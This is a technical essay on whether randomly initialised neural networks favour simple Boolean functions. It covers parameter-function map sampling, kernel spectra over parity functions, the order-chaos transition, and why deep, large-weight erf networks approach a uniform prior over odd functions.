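# When neural networks lose their simplicity bias: large weight variance, chaotic regimes and generalization

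## Random networks as a prior over Boolean functions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network with random weights to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Researchers became interested in it because it might explain why trained networks do well on new inputs. A modern network usually has many more adjustable numbers than training examples, enough to memorize images with random labels. Classical learning theory would predict that such a network fits its examples and does badly on everything else, but in practice it often generalizes, meaning that it does well on new inputs too. One explanation is that networks favor simple functions even before training. If most settings of the weights give simple functions, and the regularities in real data are also fairly simple, then almost any search for weights that fit the data should end at a function that generalizes.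 Another explanation attributes generalization mostly to the training procedure, gradient descent, and the path it takes through the space of weights.

These explanations are hard to separate if every network studied starts out with the bias. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) shows that some networks lack it. In the most extreme example, a 32-layer network with large random weights is equally likely to compute any odd function in the limit of large width (a function is odd if flipping all its input bits flips its output). Such networks make it possible to ask directly whether a network that starts without a simplicity bias still generalizes after training. Boolean functions suit this question because they give "simple" and "without a bias" exact meanings.

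### Counting the functions

A Boolean function on $n$ bits takes a string of $n$ zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. There are $2^n$ possible inputs, each with two possible outputs, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. Two bits give 4 inputs and 16 functions, including AND and OR. Most of the experiments use seven bits, which give 128 inputs and $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

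The count shows why a learner needs a bias. If it receives the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs, $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, agree with every example. On any input outside the training set, exactly half of these functions output 1. A learner that picks among them uniformly at random therefore does no better than a coin flip on the other 64 inputs, however simple the target is. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this "unbiased learner" as a baseline. A learner that beats it must favour some of the fitting functions over others.

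### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* to describe which functions a network favours. It takes each setting $\theta$ of a network's weights and biases to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with them. The map is heavily many-to-one. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes $\theta$ but not the function. Most very small changes to the weights also leave the function unchanged once the output is rounded to a bit. Each function therefore occupies some region of the space of weights, and these regions can differ in size.

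The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights land in the region belonging to $f$:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\, p(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the weights come and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the network computes $f$ and zero otherwise. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics: this is the distribution over functions before any data arrive. It depends on the architecture, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input) and the scale of the weights, so there is no such thing as *the* prior of neural networks. A second name for the same idea uses volumes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the hypothesis that generalizing solutions occupy a large volume of weight space as a consequence of simplicity bias, rather than as a separate explanation of generalization.

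Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of any substantial size, but for seven-bit inputs one can estimate it by sampling. Each sample draws random weights, runs all 128 inputs through the network, and rounds each output to a bit, which gives a 128-bit string. Over many samples, the fraction that produce a given string estimates the probability of the corresponding function.

The estimate is accurate only for common functions. The lowest nonzero frequency in a sample of $N$ draws is $1/N$, so a function that appears once may really be rarer by many orders of magnitude. Under a uniform prior, the chance of seeing any function twice in $10^{10}$ draws is around $10^{-19}$, so even one repeat is overwhelming evidence against uniformity. Finding no repeats is much weaker evidence for uniformity, because it rules out only functions with a probability well above $1/N$. A prior could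 favour simple functions by a factor of $10^{20}$ and still produce no repeats in any sample that a computer could draw.

### The sampling experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this procedure to a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one output. The neurons used the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The team checked that the network could express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so that a preference for some of them would not just reflect an inability to compute the rest. They drew $10^7$ settings of the weights from each of several distributions, and $10^{10}$ from one of them.

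The frequencies were very uneven. Ranked from most to least common, they spanned as many orders of magnitude as the size of the sample allowed, and they followed Zipf's law, under which the probability of a function is inversely proportional to its rank:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \,\ln 2^{128}} .$$

This curve has no adjustable parameters. If it holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, $P(f)$ varies over about 39 orders of magnitude. Direct counting can cover at most ten of these, so applying the curve to the rest is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

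An uneven prior is not yet a simplicity bias, because the common functions might have been complicated ones. To test this the team needed a number for the complexity of each function. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it. They substituted a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from one end and cuts it into "words", starting a new word when it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. A repetitive string needs few words and an irregular one needs many. For a string $x$ of length $L$,

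$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 L \cdot \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(\bar{x})}{2} ,$$

where $N_w$ is the number of words and $\bar{x}$ is the string read backwards. The two constant strings, all zeros and all ones, get the value $\log_2 L$, which is 7 here. With the inputs in numerical order, the function that returns its last input bit gives the string 010101..., which also needs only a handful of words.

In a sample of $10^8$ draws, every function of high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The relation took the form of a ceiling that falls exponentially:

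$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a K_{LZ}(f) + b} ,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the network and not on the function. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor. A simple function can lie below it and be rare, but no complex function turned up often.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) had already derived a bound of this form from algorithmic information theory in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. Their bound applies to a wide range of maps from inputs to outputs, provided that the map has a short description and many inputs lead to the same output. A network's parameter-function map seems to meet these conditions, since a short program can read in a list of weights and evaluate the network. But as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, the argument only predicts what form a bias will take if there is one. It does not prove that any given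 map is biased, so it allows for a network with no bias at all.

Switching between Gaussian and uniform distributions or changing the variance hardly moved the ranked curve. For ReLU networks, this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by a positive number, so rounding the output to a bit gives the same function as before. Only the size of the biases relative to the weights can matter. Other activation functions do not have this property, and the experiment did not include them. Adding ReLU layers beyond the second hidden layer did shift the samples towards lower complexity.

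The choice of complexity measure is also open to dispute. The team obtained similar plots with other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and the sensitivity of the output to changes in single input bits, though these measures do not rank all functions alike. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable way of assigning description lengths and so has some simplicity bias. On this view, presenting the Lempel-Ziv prior as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior adds little. This seems right as an objection to grand claims for Occam's razor, but it does less to weaken the narrower finding that probability falls steeply with complexity, on a scale the experimenters fixed independently of the network. A uniform prior is unbiased on every scale, because it gives every function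 the same probability.

### Very wide networks and their kernels

Counting how often each function appears is impractical beyond a few input bits, and even with seven it cannot find rare functions. For very wide networks, a theory replaces counting.

The output of a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons is a random bias plus a sum of $N$ terms, each a random weight times the activation of one neuron. The terms are independent, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution as $N$ grows. For this to work, the weights must shrink as the layer widens, and the usual convention gives each of them mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The number $\sigma_w^2$ is called the weight variance, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases, which needs no scaling. Some papers quote $\sigma_w$ instead of its square, so "$\sigma_w = 8$" means a weight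 variance of 64.

By the same argument, the network's outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian, and they are correlated because the network uses the same random weights for every input. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal established the result for networks with one hidden layer in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) by taking the layers to infinite width one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved convergence for deep networks under broad conditions in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

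A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one ingredient, the covariance between its values at each pair of inputs. For a random network this covariance is the conjugate kernel, and one can compute it layer by layer:

$$\Sigma^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big] + \sigma_b^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian variables whose covariances come from the previous layer's kernel $\Sigma^{l-1}$ for the inputs $x$ and $x'$. The recursion starts from $\sigma_w^2\,(x \cdot x')/n + \sigma_b^2$, which depends only on the inputs' overlap and lengths.

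The conjugate kernel determines the prior over Boolean functions. The network returns the sign of its output as a bit. If the outputs on two inputs have correlation $\rho$, the two bits agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 50 percent at $\rho = 0$ and about 86 percent at $\rho = 0.9$. With seven input bits, the outputs on all possible inputs are 128 correlated Gaussian numbers, and $P(f)$ is the probability that their signs match the outputs of $f$. Nearly every random network computes a constant function when all the correlations are close to one, and the prior is uniform over the $2^{128}$ functions when they are all zero.

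Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian process approximation needs checking. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled $10^7$ random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU neurons, and counted how often they produced each labelling of ten images of handwritten digits. The frequencies closely matched those from the corresponding Gaussian process. Ten images allow only 1,024 labellings, so the test provides little evidence about very rare functions, but it supports the theory where it can be tested. The team then used the Gaussian process to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting, for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, and again found that more probable labellings were simpler. Here they measured complexity as the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different label.

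The conjugate kernel describes a network before training. It also describes a network in which training adjusts the last layer only. For training of all the layers the relevant object is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Write $h(x;\theta)$ for the output on input $x$. If the weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the change in the output is approximately linear in the change in the weights, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta_0)$ gives the slope. The kernel compares these gradients at two inputs:

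$$\Theta(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta h(x;\theta_0),\ \nabla_\theta h(x';\theta_0) \big\rangle .$$

The kernel measures how much a training step that changes the output on $x'$ also changes the output on $x$. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the result that this kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. Training the network then reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, a well-understood convex problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a reasonable substitute for training the actual network when it is wide enough.

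Theorists call this regime, in which the weights barely move, lazy training. In the alternative regime, called feature learning, the hidden layers change how they represent the input during training, so a fixed kernel no longer describes the network accurately. Even in the lazy regime, a network's two kernels generally differ. Results about the prior concern the conjugate kernel, so using them to predict how a trained network behaves requires a further argument.

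### Parity functions and degree

A kernel on seven bits is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, and it helps to have a natural set of coordinates in which to read it. Parity functions supply them. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 1 or 0. A parity function multiplies together a chosen set $S$ of the input bits,

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i ,$$

and its value depends only on whether the number of $-1$s among those bits is even or odd. The degree of the parity function is the number of bits in $S$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares these functions to the sines and cosines of ordinary Fourier analysis, with degree in the role of frequency.

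On two bits there are four parity functions: the constant 1, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. AND, which returns $+1$ only when both inputs are $+1$, is a sum of all four:

$$\mathrm{AND}(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2\right).$$

Substituting the four possible inputs confirms it. The function that returns $+1$ when the two bits agree has a simpler expansion, $x_1x_2$. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every function on any number of bits has exactly one expansion into parity functions. For a function with values $\pm 1$, the squares of the coefficients add up to one, so each square gives the share of the function that belongs to that parity. For AND, each of the four parities has a share of one quarter. On seven bits there are 128 parity functions, with 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 of them at degrees 0 to 7.

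Yang and Salman measure complexity by degree, calling a function simple if parities of low degree approximate it well. This measure is mathematically convenient because both kernels of a fully connected network multiply each parity function by an eigenvalue that depends only on its degree. They concede that the measure is imperfect, and it does not always agree with Lempel-Ziv complexity. For example, the parity of all seven bits has the highest possible degree, and flipping any input bit flips its output, but its 128-bit string compresses well because a very short rule generates it. A network can therefore be biased against a function that is simple by one measure and complex by the other, so a claim that a prior favours simplicity is incomplete unless the measure is specified.

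### Order and chaos

To find what determines the correlation between a random network's outputs on different inputs, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed two nearby inputs through the layers of a wide network with tanh activations, which squash any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$. The random biases are the same for both inputs and make their representations more alike, while large random weights combined with the nonlinearity drive them apart. When the weight variance is small, the biases have the stronger effect, and the network is in the ordered regime, where the two inputs become more similar with each layer until the network hardly distinguishes them. Above a threshold that depends on the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$, the network is in the chaotic regime, where even a tiny difference between the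 inputs grows from layer to layer. The correlation settles slowly, typically over about 20 layers, so large weights have their full effect only in deep networks. At very large weight variance the correlation between distinct inputs tends to zero, which is the condition for a uniform prior. The exception is a network with tanh-like activations and no biases, where exactly opposite inputs always give exactly opposite outputs. The prior can then be uniform only over the odd functions, of which there are $2^{64}$ on seven bits.

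## The spectral argument that simplicity bias is not universal

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled only ReLU networks, so their experiment did not show whether networks with other activation functions also prefer simple functions. Yang and Salman addressed this mostly by calculation. In a very wide network, the conjugate kernel determines the prior. On seven-bit inputs the kernel is a 128-by-128 matrix, which can be summarized by eight eigenvalues, one for each degree. Yang and Salman say a network has a simplicity bias if its low-degree eigenvalues are much larger than the others, and they found networks without one.

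### A kernel that depends only on overlap

The argument applies to fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. With the bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, every input has the same squared length, $x \cdot x = n$. The recursion for the conjugate kernel starts from $\sigma_w^2\,(x \cdot y)/n + \sigma_b^2$. Each further layer computes its value for a pair $x, y$ from three numbers in the previous layer: the variance for $x$, the variance for $y$, and the covariance between them. Because all inputs have the same length, the two variances are always equal and do not depend on the input. Only the overlap $x \cdot y$ differs from pair to pair, so

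$$K(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{n}\right)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of one variable, which depends on the activation function, the variances and the depth. The neural tangent kernel has a similar recursion and takes the same form, with a different $\Phi$.

Two inputs that differ in $r$ bits have $x \cdot y / n = 1 - 2r/n$. On seven bits, $r$ runs from 0 to 7, so the 16,384 entries of the table take at most eight different values. It doesn't matter which bits differ, as one would expect, since the initial weights on all the input bits come from the same distribution.

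The next step is to find the kernel's eigenfunctions. A kernel acts on a function $f$ by taking a weighted average of its values,

$$(Kf)(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[K(x,y)\, f(y)\big],$$

with $y$ uniform over the $2^n$ inputs. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. To see that every parity function $\chi_S$ is one, let $z$ be the bit-by-bit product of $x$ and $y$, so that $z_i = x_i y_i$. The overlap $x \cdot y$ is then the sum of the $z_i$. Since $x_i^2 = 1$, we also have $y_i = x_i z_i$, which gives $\chi_S(y) = \chi_S(x)\,\chi_S(z)$. As $y$ runs over all inputs, so does $z$, and therefore

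$$(K\chi_S)(x) = \chi_S(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1 + \dots + z_n}{n}\right)\chi_S(z)\right].$$

The average on the right does not involve $x$, so it is the eigenvalue. Relabelling the bits leaves the sum $z_1 + \dots + z_n$ unchanged, which means that the eigenvalue depends on how many bits $S$ contains and not on which ones. For degree $k$ it is

$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}\right) x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k\right].$$

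The $2^n$ parity functions span all functions on $n$ bits, so the only other eigenfunctions are linear combinations of parities with the same eigenvalue.

With two bits one can write everything out. The possible overlaps, divided by $n$, are 1, 0 and $-1$, and averaging over the four inputs gives

$$\mu_0 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\Phi(1) + 2\Phi(0) + \Phi(-1)\big], \quad \mu_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\Phi(1) - \Phi(-1)\big], \quad \mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\Phi(1) - 2\Phi(0) + \Phi(-1)\big].$$

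If $\Phi$ is nearly constant, meaning the network hardly distinguishes its inputs, $\mu_0$ is close to $\Phi(1)$ and the other two are close to zero. If $\Phi$ is zero except at 1, all three equal $\Phi(1)/4$.

The eigenvalues also give a recipe for drawing a random function. In the limit of infinite width, the output of a random network has the same distribution as

$$h(x) = \sum_{S} \sqrt{\mu_{|S|}}\;\omega_S\, \chi_S(x),$$

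where $|S|$ is the number of bits in $S$ and the $\omega_S$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. So $\mu_k$ is the average squared coefficient of each parity function of degree $k$. Yang and Salman call the share of the total variance that belongs to degree $k$ its fractional variance:

$$\frac{\binom{n}{k}\mu_k}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\mu_j}.$$

A degree's share of the variance depends on both its eigenvalue and the number of parity functions of that degree. When all eight eigenvalues on seven bits are equal, degrees 3 and 4 together account for about 55 percent of the variance, because 70 of the 128 parity functions have one of those degrees. The constant function accounts for less than 1 percent.

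### The eigenvalues cannot rise with degree

Yang and Salman did find one form of simplicity bias that no fully connected network escapes. For any depth, any variances and essentially any activation function, the eigenvalues of both kernels satisfy

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \cdots \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \cdots.$$

The proof relies on $\Phi$ being a power series, $\Phi(c) = a_0 + a_1 c + a_2 c^2 + \cdots$, with no negative coefficients. This holds for the first layer, which contributes $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 c$. If two Gaussian inputs to a neuron have correlation $c$, the average product of their activations is also a power series in $c$, and its coefficients are squares. Each layer substitutes one such series into another, multiplies by $\sigma_w^2$ and adds $\sigma_b^2$, and none of these operations can produce a negative coefficient. The neural tangent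 kernel also involves products of such series, which have no negative coefficients either.

It remains to compare two eigenvalues whose degrees differ by two. From the formula for $\mu_k$,

$$\mu_{k-2} - \mu_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}\right) x_1 \cdots x_{k-2}\,\big(1 - x_{k-1}x_k\big)\right].$$

The last factor is 0 when bits $k-1$ and $k$ agree, and 2 when they differ. They differ half the time, and when they do, they cancel in the sum. The gap between the eigenvalues is therefore the average of $\Phi(s/n)\,x_1 \cdots x_{k-2}$ over the other $n-2$ bits, where $s$ is the sum of those bits. Expanding $\Phi$ into powers of $s$ gives products of bits with nonnegative coefficients. Each product averages to one if every bit occurs in it an even number of times, and to zero otherwise. The gap cannot be negative. (Yang and Salman derive an equivalent identity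 algebraically for each power of $c$, and then use induction on the number of bits to show that the gap is not negative.)

This theorem has three limitations. It does not compare even degrees with odd ones, so $\mu_1$ can exceed $\mu_0$. It also applies to individual parity functions, and the fractional variance can still rise with degree because there are more parities at the middle degrees. Most importantly, its inequalities are not strict.

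In the expression for the gap, the sum of $n-2$ bits, divided by $n$, ranges from $-(n-2)/n$ to $(n-2)/n$, which covers every possible overlap except $1$ and $-1$. Every gap is therefore zero if $\Phi$ is zero at all of these overlaps, that is, if the network's outputs are uncorrelated on any two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite. The spectrum is then flat within the even degrees and within the odd degrees. A power series can come arbitrarily close to this if its coefficients are concentrated on high enough powers. On seven bits, the largest of these overlaps is $5/7$, and $(5/7)^{20}$ is about 0.001. Large weights and depth push $\Phi$ in this direction when the activation function is S-shaped.

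### From a flat spectrum to a uniform prior

Suppose that all the eigenvalues equal the same number $\mu$. One can recover the kernel from its eigenvalues and eigenfunctions:

$$K(x,y) = \sum_S \mu_{|S|}\,\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y) = \mu \sum_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i y_i = \mu \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + x_i y_i).$$

The product is $2^n$ when $x = y$. If the inputs differ in even one bit, one of the factors is zero, and so is the product. The outputs on distinct inputs are therefore uncorrelated, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. Each output has mean zero, so it rounds to either bit value with probability $1/2$. With seven input bits there are 128 independent outputs, so every Boolean function has probability $2^{-128}$.

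If a network has no biases and its activation function is odd, as tanh is, the even eigenvalues are zero and at best the odd ones are all equal. Summing over the odd parities only,

$$K(x,y) = \frac{\mu}{2}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + x_i y_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - x_i y_i)\right].$$

This equals $2^{n-1}\mu$ when $y = x$, $-2^{n-1}\mu$ when $y = -x$, and zero otherwise. The 128 inputs form 64 opposite pairs. In each pair, one output is an independent fair coin flip and the other is its opposite. Every odd function therefore has probability $2^{-64}$, and all other functions have probability zero.

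Under this prior, the function that copies the first input bit, the parity of all seven bits, and an odd function with no pattern beyond its oddness are all equally likely. The two constant functions, which are the simplest by most measures, cannot occur. But an odd function takes only 64 bits to write down instead of 128, so the prior lacks a simplicity bias only among the odd functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues reach a uniform prior by a similar route in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023 preprint). They start from the known behaviour of correlations in very wide tanh networks. As depth and then weight variance go to infinity, the kernel becomes diagonal, which again makes the outputs independent coin flips. Their inputs consist of zeros and ones, so no two are exact opposites and the restriction to odd functions does not arise. They note that nobody has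 worked out how fast the simplicity bias disappears as a network moves into the chaotic regime.

### Random ReLU and erf networks

To compare these calculations with finite networks, Yang and Salman repeated the experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with the same two-layer architecture, using both ReLU and erf as activation functions. Erf is a smooth S-shaped curve from $-1$ to $1$, much like tanh, and its kernel has an exact formula. For each combination of activation function, weight variance and bias variance, Yang and Salman drew $10^4$ random networks and plotted the frequency of each function against its rank.

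The ReLU networks behaved as before, with a single function, presumably a constant one, making up more than 10 percent of the sample. The erf curves were flatter and flattened further as the weight variance grew. At a weight variance of 4, no function appeared more than once.

The computed spectra explain both results. For the two-layer ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 2$, degree 0 accounts for more than 80 percent of the variance. This share is also the average correlation between the outputs on two randomly chosen inputs. A typical such network computes a constant plus a small variation, and rounding the output to one bit removes much of that variation. For the two-layer erf network without biases, degree 1 accounts for most of the variance, and its share shrinks as the weight variance grows.

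So the two-layer erf networks are biased toward low degree, even though their functions rarely repeat. Seven parity functions share the variance at degree 1, each with its own random coefficient. Even if the output were a weighted sum of the seven input bits, its pattern of signs would depend on the relative sizes of seven random numbers, which allows a great many patterns, compared with only two for a constant. The rank plot mostly shows whether a few functions dominate, which is a narrower question than whether the prior favours simple functions.

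The absence of repeats among $10^4$ draws is also only weak evidence for a uniform prior. Mingard and colleagues sampled ten-layer tanh networks with 40 neurons per layer and $\sigma_w = 8$, a weight variance of 64. They estimate that the simplest functions still have about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. That is only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ per function, so any given one of them is unlikely to appear in $10^4$ draws, or even in the $10^8$ that they took. The disappearance of repeats in Yang and Salman's plot is consistent with a weakening bias but does little to show how much bias is left.

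The evidence for a nearly uniform prior comes from an erf network with 32 layers, weight variance 4 and no biases. Yang and Salman report that all the nonzero eigenvalues of its kernel are equal, and they describe the random functions as "white noise" on the odd functions. At finite depth the equality can only be approximate, because the theorem's gaps between eigenvalues are strictly positive for this network, but the gaps are small. Iterating the kernel recursion with these settings gives a correlation below 0.01 between the outputs on inputs that differ in one bit, and a degree-1 eigenvalue a few percent above the rest. The calculation assumes infinite width, whereas the ten-layer networks in the preprint had only 40 neurons per layer. Narrow deep networks may well keep more of the bias than the theory predicts.

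The argument is also limited by the number of input bits. Yang and Salman prove that for a fixed network, $n^k \mu_k$ approaches the $k$-th derivative of $\Phi$ at zero as $n$ grows. The degree-1 eigenvalue shrinks like $1/n$ and the degree-3 eigenvalue like $1/n^3$, so the ratio of the first to the second grows, however close they were on seven bits. In the 32-layer network, degree 1 would still account for only a small share of the total variance, and random functions would remain complex on the whole, but with 128 input bits the prior would be far from uniform. Longer inputs need a deeper network to reach the same flatness.

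The choice of $\pm 1$ for the bits matters less. Valle Pérez and colleagues used zeros and ones, which is equivalent to adding a bias term at the input and shrinking the first layer's weights. This should somewhat strengthen the preference for low degree. Inputs of zeros and ones also differ in length, so the argument from overlap does not apply to them directly. Yang and Salman reran their experiments on such inputs and again found a strong simplicity bias for ReLU and a bias for erf that weakened as the weight variance grew, with none they could detect at depth 32.

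*Neural Redshift* (2024) later supported the general conclusion with a different method. It measured the frequencies present in the functions themselves, without using a kernel, and also found that the bias depends on the activation function, the size of the weights and the depth. It argues that an architecture favours some particular level of complexity, which need not be low, and attributes the preference for low complexity in common networks to components such as ReLUs. This fits well with Yang and Salman's claim that a simplicity bias is not a property of neural networks as such. One counterexample is enough to establish that claim, but it does not suggest that the bias is rare among the networks people use. Mingard and colleagues remark that practitioners do not typically train with these activation functions and settings.

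### What the argument says about training

Everything so far concerns networks with random weights. Yang and Salman also make claims about training, which they support in a different way.

One consequence for training does follow from a flat conjugate kernel, but only for an infinitely wide network in which gradient descent adjusts the last layer alone. Write $X$ for the training inputs and $f^*(X)$ for their correct outputs. After training to convergence on squared error, the network's expected output on an input $x$ is

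$$\bar{h}(x) = \Sigma(x, X)\,\Sigma(X, X)^{-1} f^*(X),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the conjugate kernel. If $\Sigma$ is zero between distinct inputs, the first factor vanishes for every $x$ outside the training set. Training then leaves the output on $x$ at its random initial value, and the network does no better than chance. With the spectrum that is flat over odd degrees only, the network also learns the output on the opposite of each training input. This helps if the target is odd and hurts if it is even.

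When gradient descent adjusts all the layers, the neural tangent kernel replaces the conjugate kernel in the formula for the expected output. A flat conjugate kernel does not by itself determine what the neural tangent kernel looks like. Yang and Salman found that the neural tangent kernel generally puts a larger share of its variance on high degrees than the conjugate kernel does. Neither kernel necessarily describes a network that learns features.

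For these more realistic cases they rely on the rule of thumb that a network should learn a target of degree $k$ more easily if its kernel has a larger fractional variance at degree $k$. They tested the rule on 128-bit inputs with ReLU networks 1,000 neurons wide and up to ten hidden layers deep. Each target was a random combination of ten parity functions of the same degree, from 0 to 3. Validation loss was generally lower where the fractional variance was higher, but the relation changed with the degree and with whether training adjusted one layer or all of them. In a wider comparison that included erf networks, training all the layers beat training only the last one even in some cases where the rule predicted the opposite. They call fractional variance a rough indicator and leave a better one to future work.

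The rule did lead to two useful predictions. The first is that each degree has an optimal depth, which increases with the degree, so adding layers eventually hurts performance. Experiments on polynomials supported this. ReLU networks trained in all layers also did best at an intermediate depth of around five on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), where degree has no clear meaning. The second prediction is that training all the layers helps most with complex targets. In the experiments, training only the last layer was meaningfully better only for constant targets.

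These experiments do not show what happens to a network that starts with a nearly uniform prior. The polynomial experiments ran for 100,000 training steps, each with 1,000 freshly drawn inputs. Because the network had no small fixed training set to memorize, the results show how well it learns a target from plentiful data, not which of many fitting functions it converges to. The erf networks in the comparison had weight variances up to 5 but at most five layers, and none of the training experiments used the 32-layer network with the flat spectrum.

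## How large weights and depth flatten the spectrum

Yang and Salman found a nearly uniform prior over the odd functions in an erf network with large weights and 32 layers. With erf or tanh activations, a flat spectrum requires both large weights and many layers. Large weights make each layer reduce the correlation between two inputs, but there is a limit to how much a single layer can reduce it. A sine network can lose its simplicity bias in one layer, while a ReLU network without biases keeps it however large the weights are. All of these cases follow from a map that takes the correlation before a layer to the correlation after it.

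### The correlation map

Poole and colleagues begin with a single input. Setting both inputs equal in the recursion for the conjugate kernel gives the variance $q^l$ of what a neuron in layer $l$ receives:

$$q^{l} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2 ,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For tanh without biases, $q^l$ shrinks to zero if $\sigma_w < 1$. If $\sigma_w > 1$, it approaches a positive value $q^*$ that does not depend on the input, usually within about four layers.

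Correlations between inputs settle more slowly, so one can treat $q^*$ as already reached. Dividing the covariance by $q^*$ then gives the correlation map:

$$c^{l} = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')] + \sigma_b^2}{q^*} ,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ have variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{l-1}$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map there:

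$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big] ,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. To see where this formula comes from, consider a small change in what the neurons of one layer receive. The activation function multiplies each neuron's change by $\phi'$, and the random weights then multiply the mean square of the changes by $\sigma_w^2$. So $\chi_1$ is the average factor by which a layer stretches the squared distance between two nearby points. With both lengths fixed, that squared distance is proportional to $1-c$.

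Nearby inputs converge if $\chi_1 < 1$ (the ordered regime) and separate if $\chi_1 > 1$ (the chaotic regime). The map is a power series in $c$ with nonnegative coefficients, so it is convex on $[0, 1]$. In the chaotic regime, it therefore has exactly one fixed point $c^*$ in $[0, 1)$, and the correlation between any two inputs approaches $c^*$ if it starts in that interval.

### How fast the correlations fall

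The slope $\chi_1$ applies to nearly identical inputs, but distinct Boolean inputs are never that close when there are only a few bits. On seven bits, the closest pairs start with a correlation of $5/7$. Whether the spectrum is flat depends on what correlation such pairs converge to and how many layers they take to reach it.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the remaining distance to the fixed point shrinks exponentially with depth, like $e^{-l/\xi_c}$. The depth scale $\xi_c$ depends on the slope of the map at $c^*$:

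$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln(\text{slope at } c^*)} .$$

At the boundary between order and chaos, this slope is 1 and $\xi_c$ is infinite. On either side of the boundary, the network loses information about the original correlation within a few multiples of $\xi_c$.

For erf without biases, the expectation in the correlation map has a closed form, which Yang and Salman take from Neal's work. The map becomes

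$$c \;\mapsto\; \frac{\arcsin(\alpha c)}{\arcsin \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{q^*}{q^* + 1/2} .$$

In the chaotic regime the fixed point is $c^* = 0$, where the slope is $\alpha/\arcsin\alpha$. As the weight variance grows, $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and the slope falls, but never below $2/\pi \approx 0.637$. So a single erf layer can shrink a small correlation by at most a factor of about 1.57, however large the weight variance.

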